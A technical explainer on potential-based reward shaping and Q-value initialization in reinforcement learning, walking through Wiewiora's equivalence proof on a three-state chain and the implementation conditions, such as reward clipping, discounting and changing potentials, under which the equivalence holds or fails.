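# Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Q-Value Initialization: When They Are the Same and When They Differ

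## Two ways to give a Q-learner prior knowledge

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner works out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Its designer often knows something about the task beforehand, such as that squares near the exit of a maze are worth more than squares far from it. There are two simple ways to give the learner this knowledge. Potential-based reward shaping turns it into extra rewards, which the learner receives on every move along with the task's own rewards. Q-value initialization puts it into the learner's table of estimates before the first move and leaves the rewards unchanged. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the two methods lead to the same behaviour for a broad class of learners.

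### What a Q-learner does

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In an episodic task, an episode ends when the learner enters a terminal state, and a new one begins.

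The learner tries to maximize its return, the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 at the end of 15 steps is worth 0.86, and at the end of 17 steps 0.84. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The optimal value V\*(s) is the expected return from state s under an optimal policy. The optimal Q-value Q\*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards, so V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s,a) over the actions in that state.

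The learner does not know Q\*. In the tabular case it keeps a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each pair of state and action, and Q-learning, the most widely known method of this kind, corrects one entry after every move:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ, where δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α scales the correction. The temporal-difference (TD) error δ is the difference between the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) and the current Q-value, which the update moves towards the target. Using the learner's own estimate of the next state's value in the target is called bootstrapping. If s′ is terminal, the target is just r.

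Murphy notes that tabular Q-learning converges to Q\* if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. These conditions do not depend on the starting values, so the starting values affect how long the learner takes to converge and what it does before then, but not the final Q-values.

The learner cannot always pick the action that looks best, because it has to keep trying every action. An ε-greedy learner picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. A softmax (or Boltzmann) learner gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly the learner spreads its choices. Murphy compares the two for a pair of actions with estimated values of 4 and 6. With ε = 0.1, the ε-greedy learner takes the better action 95% of the time, and the softmax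 learner with τ = 1 takes it 88% of the time. If the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, the ε-greedy learner still takes the better action 95% of the time, but the softmax learner takes it only 55% of the time.

### A chain of three states

A very small task is enough to follow most of the arguments about shaping and initialization. Three states s1, s2 and s3 stand in a row, with a terminal goal G to the right of s3. The learner starts in s1 and has two actions, left and right, which move it one place in that direction; left in s1 leaves it in s1. Entering G brings a reward of 1 and every other move brings 0. The discount factor is 0.9. (The chain is a variant of a one-dimensional grid world in Murphy's overview, where one of the two actions in the first state ends the episode without a reward.)

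We can compute the optimal values by working backwards from the goal. From s3 the learner can enter G immediately, so V\*(s3) = 1. From s2 its best move is to s3, which earns no reward but lets it collect the 1 a step later, so V\*(s2) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V\*(s1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The remaining entries in the table are for moves to the left, which earn no reward, so each entry is 0.9 times the optimal value of the state the move leads to.

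| State | Q\*(s, left) | Q\*(s, right) | V\*(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |

Even this chain shows why a designer might want to help the learner. Its reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every move earns nothing. If all Q-values start at zero and the learner breaks ties at random, every TD error is zero until the learner reaches G, so it learns nothing before then. Starting from s1, it takes 12 random moves on average to get there, although three would be enough. On a chain of 100 states of the same design, the average is 10,100. The first success corrects only the Q-value for moving right in s3. If the learner then walks straight to G in each later episode, the correction spreads back by one state per episode. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, counts sparse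 and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient reinforcement learning.

### Potentials and shaping rewards

Rewarding the learner for progress, the obvious remedy, can teach it the wrong behavior. Murphy's example is a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The same problem arises on the chain if the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each move to the right. Entering G from s3 then earns 1.5 and ends the episode. If the learner instead steps back to s2 and forward again forever, it collects 0.5 on every second move. The return is 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so the optimal policy for the new rewards never reaches the goal.

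Potential-based shaping avoids this by also charging for moves in the wrong direction. The designer first chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how good the state seems. The extra reward for a move from s to s′, the shaping reward, is then

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the learner receives r + F in place of r. In navigation tasks the potential usually comes from the distance to the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, for example, compare a potential that uses the straight-line distance with one that uses the length of the shortest open path. Other designers have derived potentials from demonstrations or from a specification in temporal logic, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) brings in a model that handles both images and text. Nothing in the formula requires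 the guess to be right.

Suppose the designer of the chain chooses Φ(s1) = 0.2, Φ(s2) = 0.5 and Φ(s3) = 0.8, with Φ(G) = 0. These potentials rank the three states correctly but are well below their true values. Moving from s1 to s2 now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, moving from s2 to s3 gives 0.22, and stepping back from s2 to s1 gives −0.32. Entering G from s3 gives the task reward of 1 minus the potential of s3, which is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

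Over a whole episode, these extra rewards telescope. Each intermediate state's potential is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. This leaves only the potential of the last state, which is zero at G, and minus the potential of the first. On the direct route from s1, the discounted shaping rewards sum to 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.81 × 0.8 = −0.2, which is −Φ(s1). They also sum to −0.2 on a route that goes back from s2 to s1 once before heading for the goal.

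So shaping lowers the return from a given start state by the same amount whatever the learner does, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This result made the method popular. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that, under standard conditions and for any choice of Φ, any policy that is optimal with the shaping rewards is also optimal without them. It also showed that no extra reward of a form other than F can guarantee this if the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and transitions. The Q-values themselves do change. With shaping, the optimal Q-value of an action in s is Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s), so moving right in s1 is worth 0.61 rather than 0.81. The online course notes *Reward shaping* mistakenly have a plus sign in this formula. Adding Φ(s) to a shaped learner's Q-values recovers the true values.

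The 1999 guarantee covers the policy the learner ends up with, not how long learning takes. The same course notes include a demonstration on a small grid world. With the sign of a sensible potential flipped, so that it rewarded moves away from the goal, Q-learning still reached a near-optimal policy, but it took longer than with no shaping.

### The shaped learner and the initialized learner

Wiewiora compares two learners that differ only in how they receive Φ. The shaped learner, L, starts from some table of Q-values Q₀(s,a) and receives r + F on every move. The initialized learner, L′, starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. Both use the same update rule, learning rate and way of choosing actions.

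Q₀ is very often zero everywhere. On the chain, L then starts with a table of zeros, while L′ starts with 0.2 for both actions in s1, 0.5 for both in s2 and 0.8 for both in s3. Neither learner initially prefers left or right in any state. The guess has an effect only after the learner has moved. When L first goes right from s1, its TD error is the shaping reward, 0.25. L′ receives no reward for the same move, but its estimates are 0.2 in s1 and 0.5 in s2, so its TD error is also 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25.

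L′ must start from the potential, not from the shaping reward F. In the course notes' grid world, the potential of one square is 0.6, so an initialized learner should start with 0.6 for all four actions there. The worked example in the notes mistakenly uses the values of F instead, which are 0.12 for moving right, −0.24 for moving left and −0.06 for each of the other two actions. A learner that starts with these values ranks moving right highest before it has any experience, and it does not match a shaped learner that starts from zero.

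The 2003 claim is that L and L′ are equivalent learners. Given the same experiences, they change their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state, as they do for ε-greedy and softmax learners. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) restates the claim for tasks in which the reward and the potential also depend on a goal. In that version, one learner receives shaped rewards and starts with Q-values of zero, while the other receives the original rewards and starts with Φ as its Q-values.

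If the claim holds, initialization seems the simpler choice. It takes one pass over the table before learning starts, whereas shaping means changing the learning loop and computing potentials on every move. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora advised initializing the Q-values and leaving the algorithm alone. He thought shaping might still help somewhat in continuous state spaces, but left the analysis of that case to others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives a practical reason to keep shaping in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table. Setting the initial Q-values to chosen numbers can be difficult there, and the designer may not want to do it.

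## The proof that the two learners are the same

On the first move from s1, the shaped learner L and the initialized learner L′ had the same TD error, 0.25. Wiewiora proved in two short theorems that the learners remain equivalent throughout learning. The first theorem is about their Q-tables, and the second is about their choice of actions.

### Both tables change by the same amounts

An experience is a list of four items, ⟨s, a, r, s′⟩: the learner took action a in state s, received the task reward r and moved to s′. The shaping reward is not part of the experience. L works it out from s and s′ and adds it to r. Let ΔQ(s,a) be the total change that learning has made to an entry in L's table since the start, and ΔQ′(s,a) the same for L′. The current entries are then

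Q(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + ΔQ(s,a)

Q′(s,a) = Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) + ΔQ′(s,a)

By Theorem 1, ΔQ(s,a) always equals ΔQ′(s,a) if both learners go through the same sequence of experiences with the same learning rates. Subtracting the first line from the second then gives Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) at every step. The two tables differ by an offset that depends on the state but not on the action, so they are not numerically identical, as Bahrpeyma stresses.

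The proof is by induction. At the start both changes are zero in every entry, so they agree. (Wiewiora words this case a little differently. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, begin from the moment before either learner has experienced anything, which is clearer.) Now suppose that the changes agree in every entry after some number of experiences, and that the next experience is ⟨s, a, r, s′⟩. The TD error of L is

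δ = r + F(s,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Writing out F, and splitting each Q-value into its starting value and its change, gives

δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

L′ receives no shaping reward, so its TD error is

δ′ = r + γ max Q′(s′,a′) − Q′(s,a)

Splitting these Q-values in the same way gives

δ′ = r + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s,a)

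This line has ΔQ where ΔQ′ should stand, because the two are equal by assumption. The potential Φ(s′) is inside the maximum, but it is the same number for every action a′. Adding the same number to every item on a list raises the largest item by that number, so Φ(s′) can move outside the maximum. The factor γ in front of the maximum still applies to it, which gives γΦ(s′):

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′,a′) + ΔQ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

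This equals δ. Both learners add αδ to their entry for s and a and leave all other entries alone, so the changes are still equal after the update.

The proof also explains the form of the shaping reward F. L′ never computes F, but both terms of F appear in its TD error. The term γΦ(s′) comes from the target, where L′ bootstraps from its estimate of the next state, and −Φ(s) comes from the old estimate, which L′ subtracts from the target. If s′ is terminal, L′ does not bootstrap, and the two learners' TD errors agree as long as the terminal state has a potential of zero, as G has on the chain.

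The proof allows the learning rate to change over time, as long as it changes in the same way for both learners. The environment can change too, which Devlin and Kudenko used to extend the theorem to n agents that learn side by side. An experience then has 2n + 2 items, since it includes the action and reward of every agent. From each agent's perspective, the environment changes as the others learn, but the same proof steps still apply to its own update. Φ, however, must stay fixed. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) showed that if the potential of s′ has changed since the start, L receives the new value while L′ still relies on the old one.

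The same induction works for a designer who knows the task's probabilities and computes Q-values without trial and error. Each update then replaces the whole table at once and averages over all possible next states. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* contains the proof for such updates. The proof needs one more step, taking Φ(s) out of the average, which is possible because Φ(s) does not depend on the next state.

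### Both learners choose actions with the same probabilities

Theorem 1 compares tables, which affect behavior only through the rule for choosing actions. Wiewiora defines an advantage-based policy as one whose action probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between the Q-values there. A policy is advantage-based if adding any constant c to all the Q-values in a state leaves these probabilities unchanged.

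Adding the same constant c to every Q-value in a state doesn't change a greedy policy, because the same action still has the largest Q-value. It doesn't change an ε-greedy policy either, because the random choices don't depend on the Q-values. In a softmax policy, the constant multiplies every term exp(Q/τ) by exp(c/τ), and this factor cancels when the policy divides each term by their sum. Q-values of 4 and 6 therefore give the same action probabilities as 104 and 106. A policy that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values would change, because it would choose the better action with a probability of 60% in the first case and about 50% in the second.

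Theorem 2 is that L and L′ choose their next action with the same probabilities if they have learned from the same sequence of experiences and use the same advantage-based policy. This follows directly from Theorem 1, because the Q-values of L′ in any state s are those of L plus Φ(s), and adding the same amount to every action's Q-value doesn't change the probabilities an advantage-based policy gives. Wiewiora adds that almost all policies in reinforcement learning are advantage-based.

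### Three experiences on the chain

The chain of three states illustrates both theorems. Suppose the designer has guessed the optimal values exactly, so Φ(s1) = 0.81, Φ(s2) = 0.9 and Φ(s3) = 1, with Φ(G) = 0. Let Q₀ be zero everywhere and the learning rate be 0.5. L starts with a table of zeros, and L′ starts with 0.81 for both actions in s1, 0.9 for both in s2 and 1 for both in s3.

The learners go right from s1, then left from s2, and later right from s3 into the goal.

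| Experience | r | F | TD error of L and L′ | New Q | New Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, right, to s2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| s2, left, to s1 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.171 | −0.0855 | 0.8145 |
| s3, right, to G | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(To get from s1 to s3 between the second and third rows, the learners have to move right twice. Both TD errors are zero on these moves, so the table leaves them out.)

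Only the second experience changes either learner's estimates. L receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Its estimates are all zero, so this is also its TD error. L therefore lowers its entry for left in s2 by half of 0.171. L′ receives no reward for the move. Its target is 0.9 times its best estimate in s1, or 0.729, and its current estimate is 0.9. Its TD error is again −0.171, so it lowers its entry from 0.9 to 0.8145.

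The full tables at the end are as follows.

| State | Q(s, left) | Q(s, right) | Q′(s, left) | Q′(s, right) | Q′ − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s2 | −0.0855 | 0 | 0.8145 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the potential, as Theorem 1 requires. In s2, both learners' Q-values are now 0.0855 higher for right than for left. With either table, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 therefore goes right 95% of the time, and a softmax learner with a temperature of 0.1 goes right 70% of the time.

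Khabibullaev and Dandekar use the equivalence to explain why shaping can speed up learning: the learner in effect starts from the estimate Φ instead of from zero. L's table starts from zero, but the values it is moving toward are also lower by Φ(s). For left in s2, that value is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. L's entry of −0.0855 is halfway from zero to −0.171, just as the entry of L′ is halfway from 0.9 to 0.729.

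### The potential does not steer the first choice

Even an exactly correct potential gives neither learner a reason to go right on its first move. Φ(s) raises the values of all actions in s by the same amount, so if Q₀ is also equal across those actions, neither learner has a basis for its first choice in s.

The potential affects an action's value through the state that the action leads to. A learner in s2 has not yet learned that right leads to s3 and left to s1, so it cannot compare the potentials of the two neighbors before it moves. After going left, it reaches s1, which has a potential of 0.81, and lowers its value for that action. L does this because of the shaping reward and L′ because of its target.

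Both learners have gone right from s3 and reached the goal, but each still has equal entries for the two actions there. The reward of 1 equaled Φ(s3), so the TD error was zero, and neither learner has yet learned that left is worse. With this potential, a greedy learner that breaks ties at random will eventually go left exactly once in each of the three states. The TD error is −0.081 in s1, −0.171 in s2 and −0.19 in s3. Each time, the entry for left falls below zero (or below Φ(s) in the table of L′) while the entry for right stays the same, so the learner never goes left from that state again. If the potentials are lower than the optimal values, a first move to the right can raise its entry instead, which affects exploration.

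A designer who knows which action is good, and not only which state, can convey this through a potential that depends on both the state and the action. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora et al., 2003) extended shaping to such potentials. With a potential on states alone, the agent has to discover from the rewards which action to choose. If the learners use a table, the designer can more simply give right a higher starting value than left in Q₀. Both learners then prefer right from their first move, and they remain equivalent because Theorem 1 holds for any Q₀.

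### Do the learners have the same experiences?

Both theorems assume that L and L′ learn from the same sequence of experiences. In practice, each learner chooses its own actions and collects its own experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), which derives potentials from recorded behavior, argues in an appendix that shaping and initialization have the same effect only under "unrealistically strict conditions", namely the same sequence of samples.

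The objection would be a serious one if small differences in behavior could arise between the learners and then grow. Theorem 2 rules this out. Suppose that L and L′ learn separately, each in its own copy of the task. Call everything that has happened to a learner so far (its states, actions and task rewards) its history h. Any given history then has the same probability for L as for L′. This is clearly true at the start, when the history is only a start state that the task has picked. If it is true for histories of some length, consider a history h that ends in state s, and extend it by one experience:

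P(h, a, r, s′) = P(h) × π(a | h) × p(r, s′ | s, a)

Here P(h) is the probability of the history so far, π(a | h) is the probability that a learner with this history takes action a, and the last factor is the probability that the task responds with r and s′. The first factor is the same for both learners by assumption. The second is the same by Theorem 2, because learners with the same history h have the same experiences. The third does not depend on the learner. So the product is the same for both learners, and by induction they assign the same probability to histories of every length.

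Anything we can calculate from a history therefore has the same distribution for both learners. For example, they take the same number of moves on average to reach G for the first time, and they have the same expected task reward in the tenth episode. Wiewiora's abstract describes the two learners' behavior as indistinguishable, and Devlin and Kudenko (2011) conclude that at any time in learning the two learners make the same decisions with the same probabilities. Neither paper writes out the step from equal probabilities to equal histories, but that step requires no further assumptions about the task.

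Individual runs of the two learners will normally differ, as two runs of L alone would, unless the learners and their copies of the task share random numbers. Suppose each learner draws a number between 0 and 1 and goes right if the number is below its probability of going right. In s2, after the experiences in the table, that probability is 0.95 for both ε-greedy learners, so they take the same action if they draw the same number. If the two copies of the task also share random numbers, the next state and reward are the same too. The learners then have the same experiences throughout learning, as Theorem 1 assumes.

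This gives a way to test an implementation by running both learners with the same random numbers and checking after every update that Q′(s,a) − Q(s,a) equals Φ(s), up to rounding. However, rounding can break a tie between two actions in one table but not in the other, after which the runs differ. It is safer to record one sequence of experiences and feed it to both learners, which is all Theorem 1 requires. Someone who compares learning curves from separate runs should average over many runs and plot only the task reward, because the total that L receives also includes shaping rewards.

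*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* also concludes in its appendix that shaping leaves the efficiency of learning unchanged. This is true compared with a learner that starts from Φ, as the appendix's proposition requires, but not compared with one that has never received Φ in any form. Given the same moves on the chain, a learner with zeros in its table and no shaping rewards changes only the entry for right in s3, from 0 to 0.5. It still has no preference in s2, where L and L′ have already learned to avoid going left.

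### Sarsa, other TD methods and eligibility traces

Wiewiora proved the result only for Q-learning. He stated without proof that it extends to Sarsa, other TD methods, and versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces.

Sarsa differs from Q-learning in its target. In place of the largest Q-value in s′, it uses the Q-value of the action a′ that the learner actually takes there. If Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) before the update, the two TD errors are

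δ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

δ′ = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)] = δ

This proof is easier than the one for Q-learning because it involves no maximum. The next action a′ is now part of the experience, and by Theorem 2 both learners choose it with the same probabilities.

The same proof applies to other one-step methods if adding a constant to all the Q-values in s′ adds the same constant to the learner's estimate of that state. This is true of the maximum, a single Q-value, and an average whose weights sum to 1. Expected Sarsa uses such an average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which are the same for both learners. Some TD methods keep only one value V(s) for each state. For these, the shaped learner's TD error is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and an unshaped learner whose values start higher by Φ has the same error. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this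 identity for the critic, the part of an actor-critic method that estimates state values.

An eligibility trace is a number that measures how recently the learner visited a state-action pair. It increases at each visit and then decays. After every move, the learner changes every entry in its table by αδ times that entry's trace, so a surprising reward also affects the values of earlier actions. The traces depend on which pairs the learner has visited and, in some versions, on whether its last action was greedy. L and L′ therefore have the same traces if they have had the same experiences. Since δ is also the same, each entry changes by the same amount in both tables, and the induction holds as before.

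## Checking the conditions in a given algorithm

The proof uses only a few properties of the learner, but L and L′ may not match if an algorithm lacks one of them. These properties concern how the learner estimates the value of the next state, how it chooses actions, and how its code processes rewards before each update. The potential must also stay fixed and depend only on the state.

### Estimating the value of the next state

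As we saw with the proof, adding a constant c to all the Q-values in s′ must add the same c to the learner's estimate of that state. If B(Q) is the estimate that a learner computes from its Q-values in s′, the condition is

B(Q + c) = B(Q) + c

The maximum in Q-learning, the single Q-value in Sarsa and the weighted average in expected Sarsa meet this condition. Some algorithms avoid overestimating values by taking the smaller of two estimates from separate tables, which also meets the condition as long as both tables start from Φ.

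Soft Q-learning, which favors policies that keep some randomness, replaces the maximum with a smooth version of it, τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ). Adding c to every Q-value multiplies each term of the sum by exp(c/τ), and the logarithm turns this factor back into c:

τ log Σ exp((Q(s′,a′) + c)/τ) = c + τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ)

So soft Q-learning also meets the conditions. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), a paper on recovering rewards from demonstrations, has a related result for the end of learning. When γ = 1 and transitions are deterministic, shaping does not change the action probabilities computed from the soft Q-values.

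A Monte Carlo learner does not bootstrap. After the episode ends, it moves Q(s,a) toward the return G that followed the action. L and L′ still agree if the terminal state has a potential of zero, because the shaping rewards in L's return then telescope to −Φ(s). L's error is G − Φ(s) − Q(s,a), which equals the error of L′, G − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]. If the learner keeps a plain average of the returns, the first return replaces the starting value. From then on, the potential affects only how that action compares with actions the learner has not yet tried.

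Some learners use data from a different policy and correct for this by multiplying the next Q-value by a ratio of probabilities, ρ. The constant c then becomes ρc. Since ρ averages 1, L and L′ make the same updates on average, but individual updates can differ.

Clipping the next state's estimated value to a range can do more damage. A designer who knows that all returns on the chain are between 0 and 1 might clip to that range. Suppose the potential is 1 in s1, s2 and s3. L then receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 on every move that does not end the episode, and a total of 1 − 1 = 0 for entering G. Without clipping, the optimal values for L would be −0.19 in s1, −0.1 in s2 and 0 in s3. Clipping turns all three into 0, so the target for every move that stays on the chain is −0.1. L ends up with equal entries for left and right in s1 and s2, and more training does not teach it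 to go right there. L′ is unaffected, because its values stay between 0.729 and 1. To match L′, L would have to clip to the range from −Φ(s′) to 1 − Φ(s′).

### Choosing actions

The action rule must be advantage-based. Greedy, ε-greedy and fixed-temperature softmax rules qualify. So does a rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, such as picking the action with the largest Q(s,a) + b/√N(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s and b is a constant. Both learners have the same counts after the same experiences, so Φ(s) still raises every action's score equally.

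Choosing actions in proportion to their Q-values fails, as the last section showed, and so does comparing Q-values with a fixed threshold. Suppose a learner takes the first action on its list with a Q-value of at least 0.5, and picks at random if there is none. After the three experiences in the last section, L's Q-values in s2 were −0.0855 for left and 0 for right, while L′ had 0.8145 and 0.9. L therefore picks at random. If left comes first on the list, L′ goes left every time, even though its Q-value for right is higher.

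A softmax rule fails if its temperature depends on the size of the Q-values. If the temperature were one tenth of the largest absolute Q-value in the state, L would go right in s2 more than 99.9% of the time, and L′ only 72% of the time. A temperature that depends on the number of visits, or on the gap between the best and worst Q-values, doesn't cause this problem.

If a designer wants to keep a rule that is not advantage-based, L can add Φ(s) to its Q-values before applying the rule. Both learners then use the same values to choose actions.

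### Rewards and the discount factor

L must receive exactly r + F. Many programs clip or rescale rewards in a wrapper, a layer of code between the task and the learner, so it matters whether F is added before or after this step. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) used a safe order in its experiments on Atari video games. The standard wrappers clip the game's rewards to −1, 0 or 1, and the paper's code adds the shaping reward afterwards, just before it computes the targets.

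With the opposite order, even the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy can fail. Suppose the potentials of s1, s2 and s3 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and going left from s3 now leads back to s1. The shaped rewards are 0.25 from s1 to s2, 0.22 from s2 to s3, −0.62 from s3 to s1, and 0.2 from s3 to G. If the code then replaces each reward with its sign, the discounted return from s1 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for going directly to G. One trip around the loop gives 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, and repeating it forever gives about 4.02. The optimal policy for the clipped rewards therefore never enters G.

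If an algorithm divides r + F by a constant k, the equivalence is easier to restore. L then behaves like a learner with task rewards r/k and potential Φ/k, so it matches an initialized learner that also divides its rewards by k and starts from Q₀ + Φ/k. This fix doesn't work for normalization by a running average or standard deviation, because the statistics change during learning and L and L′ compute them from different rewards. Bahrpeyma includes reward normalization among the parts of deep learning pipelines that are relevant to whether shaping keeps its guarantees. Normalizing only the task reward and adding F afterwards is safer.

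Wrappers that repeat each action for several frames and add up the rewards can cause a similar error. The code should compute F once, from the states before and after the whole block. If it computes F at every frame instead, the potentials of the frames in between cancel only if γ = 1.

F must also use the same γ as the learner's update. Suppose the chain's designer uses the state numbers 1, 2 and 3 as potentials and shapes with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learner discounts by 0.9. Moving right from s1 or s2 then earns 1, moving back earns −1, and entering G earns 1 − 3 = −2. From s3, stepping back and forth forever has a return of −1/1.9, or about −0.53, which is higher than the −2 for entering the goal. With the correct F, stepping back and forth has a return of −3, so entering the goal is better again. The plain difference is correct only for learners with γ = 1.

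### Potentials that change during learning

Designers often want to revise a potential while the learner trains. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, for example, describes a method that keeps improving its potential throughout training. Such revisions make shaping no longer equivalent to initialization, but Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that they need not change the optimal policy.

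Write Φ(s,t) for the potential of s at time t, and let the learner arrive in s at time t and in s′ at time t′. The shaping reward is now

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

Suppose L and L′ have matched so far, and the learner now enters, for the first time, a state whose potential has changed since the start, at time 0. L′ still has the old potential in its table, so the TD errors differ:

δ − δ′ = γ[Φ(s′,t′) − Φ(s′,0)]

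Each learner multiplies its error by α and changes only the entry for the action it took, so the difference between the two tables is no longer the same for every action in s. Suppose the potentials on the chain are again 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, all of L's entries are zero, and α = 0.5. The designer then raises Φ(s3) from 0.8 to 1 before the first move from s2 to s3. L's entry for right in s2 becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.5) = 0.2. L′ has a TD error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so its entry rises from 0.5 to 0.61. The tables now differ by 0.41 for right and by 0.5 for left.

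Other starting values would not help, because the amount that L′ has to match depends on the potential when the learner arrives in s3, which nobody knows before learning begins. Devlin and Kudenko also consider resetting the table of L′ whenever the potential changes, but this would erase what the learner has learned. Other ways of correcting the table during learning may avoid that loss, but Devlin and Kudenko point out that these are no longer initialization.

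The optimal policy stays the same because the shaping rewards still telescope, leaving only the negative of the first state's potential when it was visited. This works only if, when leaving a state, L subtracts the same potential value it used on arriving. Code that looks up Φ(s) again during the update may subtract a different value.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their result by giving a Q-learner useless potentials that never converged. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the learner entered it. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher farther from the goal. In both versions the learner found the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes, as it did without shaping, but it took longer. The mismatch between L and L′ therefore affects how a single learner explores, but not the policy it finally learns.

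Adamczyk and colleagues set the potential Φ(s) to a constant η times the largest current Q-value in s, and they prove that no fixed potential gives the same updates. Two successful moves on the chain illustrate this, with η = 0.05, α = 0.5 and all Q-values starting at zero. The first time the learner goes right from s3, every potential is still zero, so the TD error is 1 and the Q-value for that move rises to 0.5. This raises Φ(s3) to 0.025, so the second time the error is 1 − 0.025 − 0.5 = 0.475. With any fixed potential or starting value, the second error would be half the first, so a first error of 1 would be followed by 0.5.

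They also prove convergence when the learner's updates average over all possible next states and η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) (about 0.053 for γ = 0.9). The potential then approaches η/(1 + η) times V\*(s). The theorem as stated omits the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it. A designer cannot initialize the Q-table with this potential, because V\* is what the learner is trying to find.

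In practice, much larger values of η worked better. On 40 Atari games, an η of about 2 gave the best overall scores, and tuning η for each game improved on the unshaped learner by more than 10% in 21 games. That count somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Adamczyk and colleagues chose the best of six nonzero values for each game using the same runs they report.

### Potentials that depend on the action

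With the action-dependent potentials of Wiewiora et al., the shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), where a′ is the next action. If L′ starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s,a) and both learners use Sarsa, their TD errors still agree:

δ′ = r + γ[Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′,a′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a)] = δ

The two tables now differ by Φ(s,a), which varies across the actions in a state, so the learners can rank actions differently. To behave like L′, L must add Φ(s,a) back to its Q-values before choosing an action. In Q-learning, the a′ in the target, both in F and in the Q-value, must also be the action that maximizes Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′,a′).

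Leaving out this step can turn good advice into bad. Suppose the designer of the chain gives right a potential of 0.5 and left a potential of 0 in every state. L's entries should converge to Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s,a), which in s1 is 0.729 for left and 0.31 for right. A learner that took the action with the largest entry would go left in s1, s2 and s3. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give an even simpler example. If one recommended action has a potential of 1, everything else has 0, and there is no discounting, taking that action earns a shaping reward of −1.

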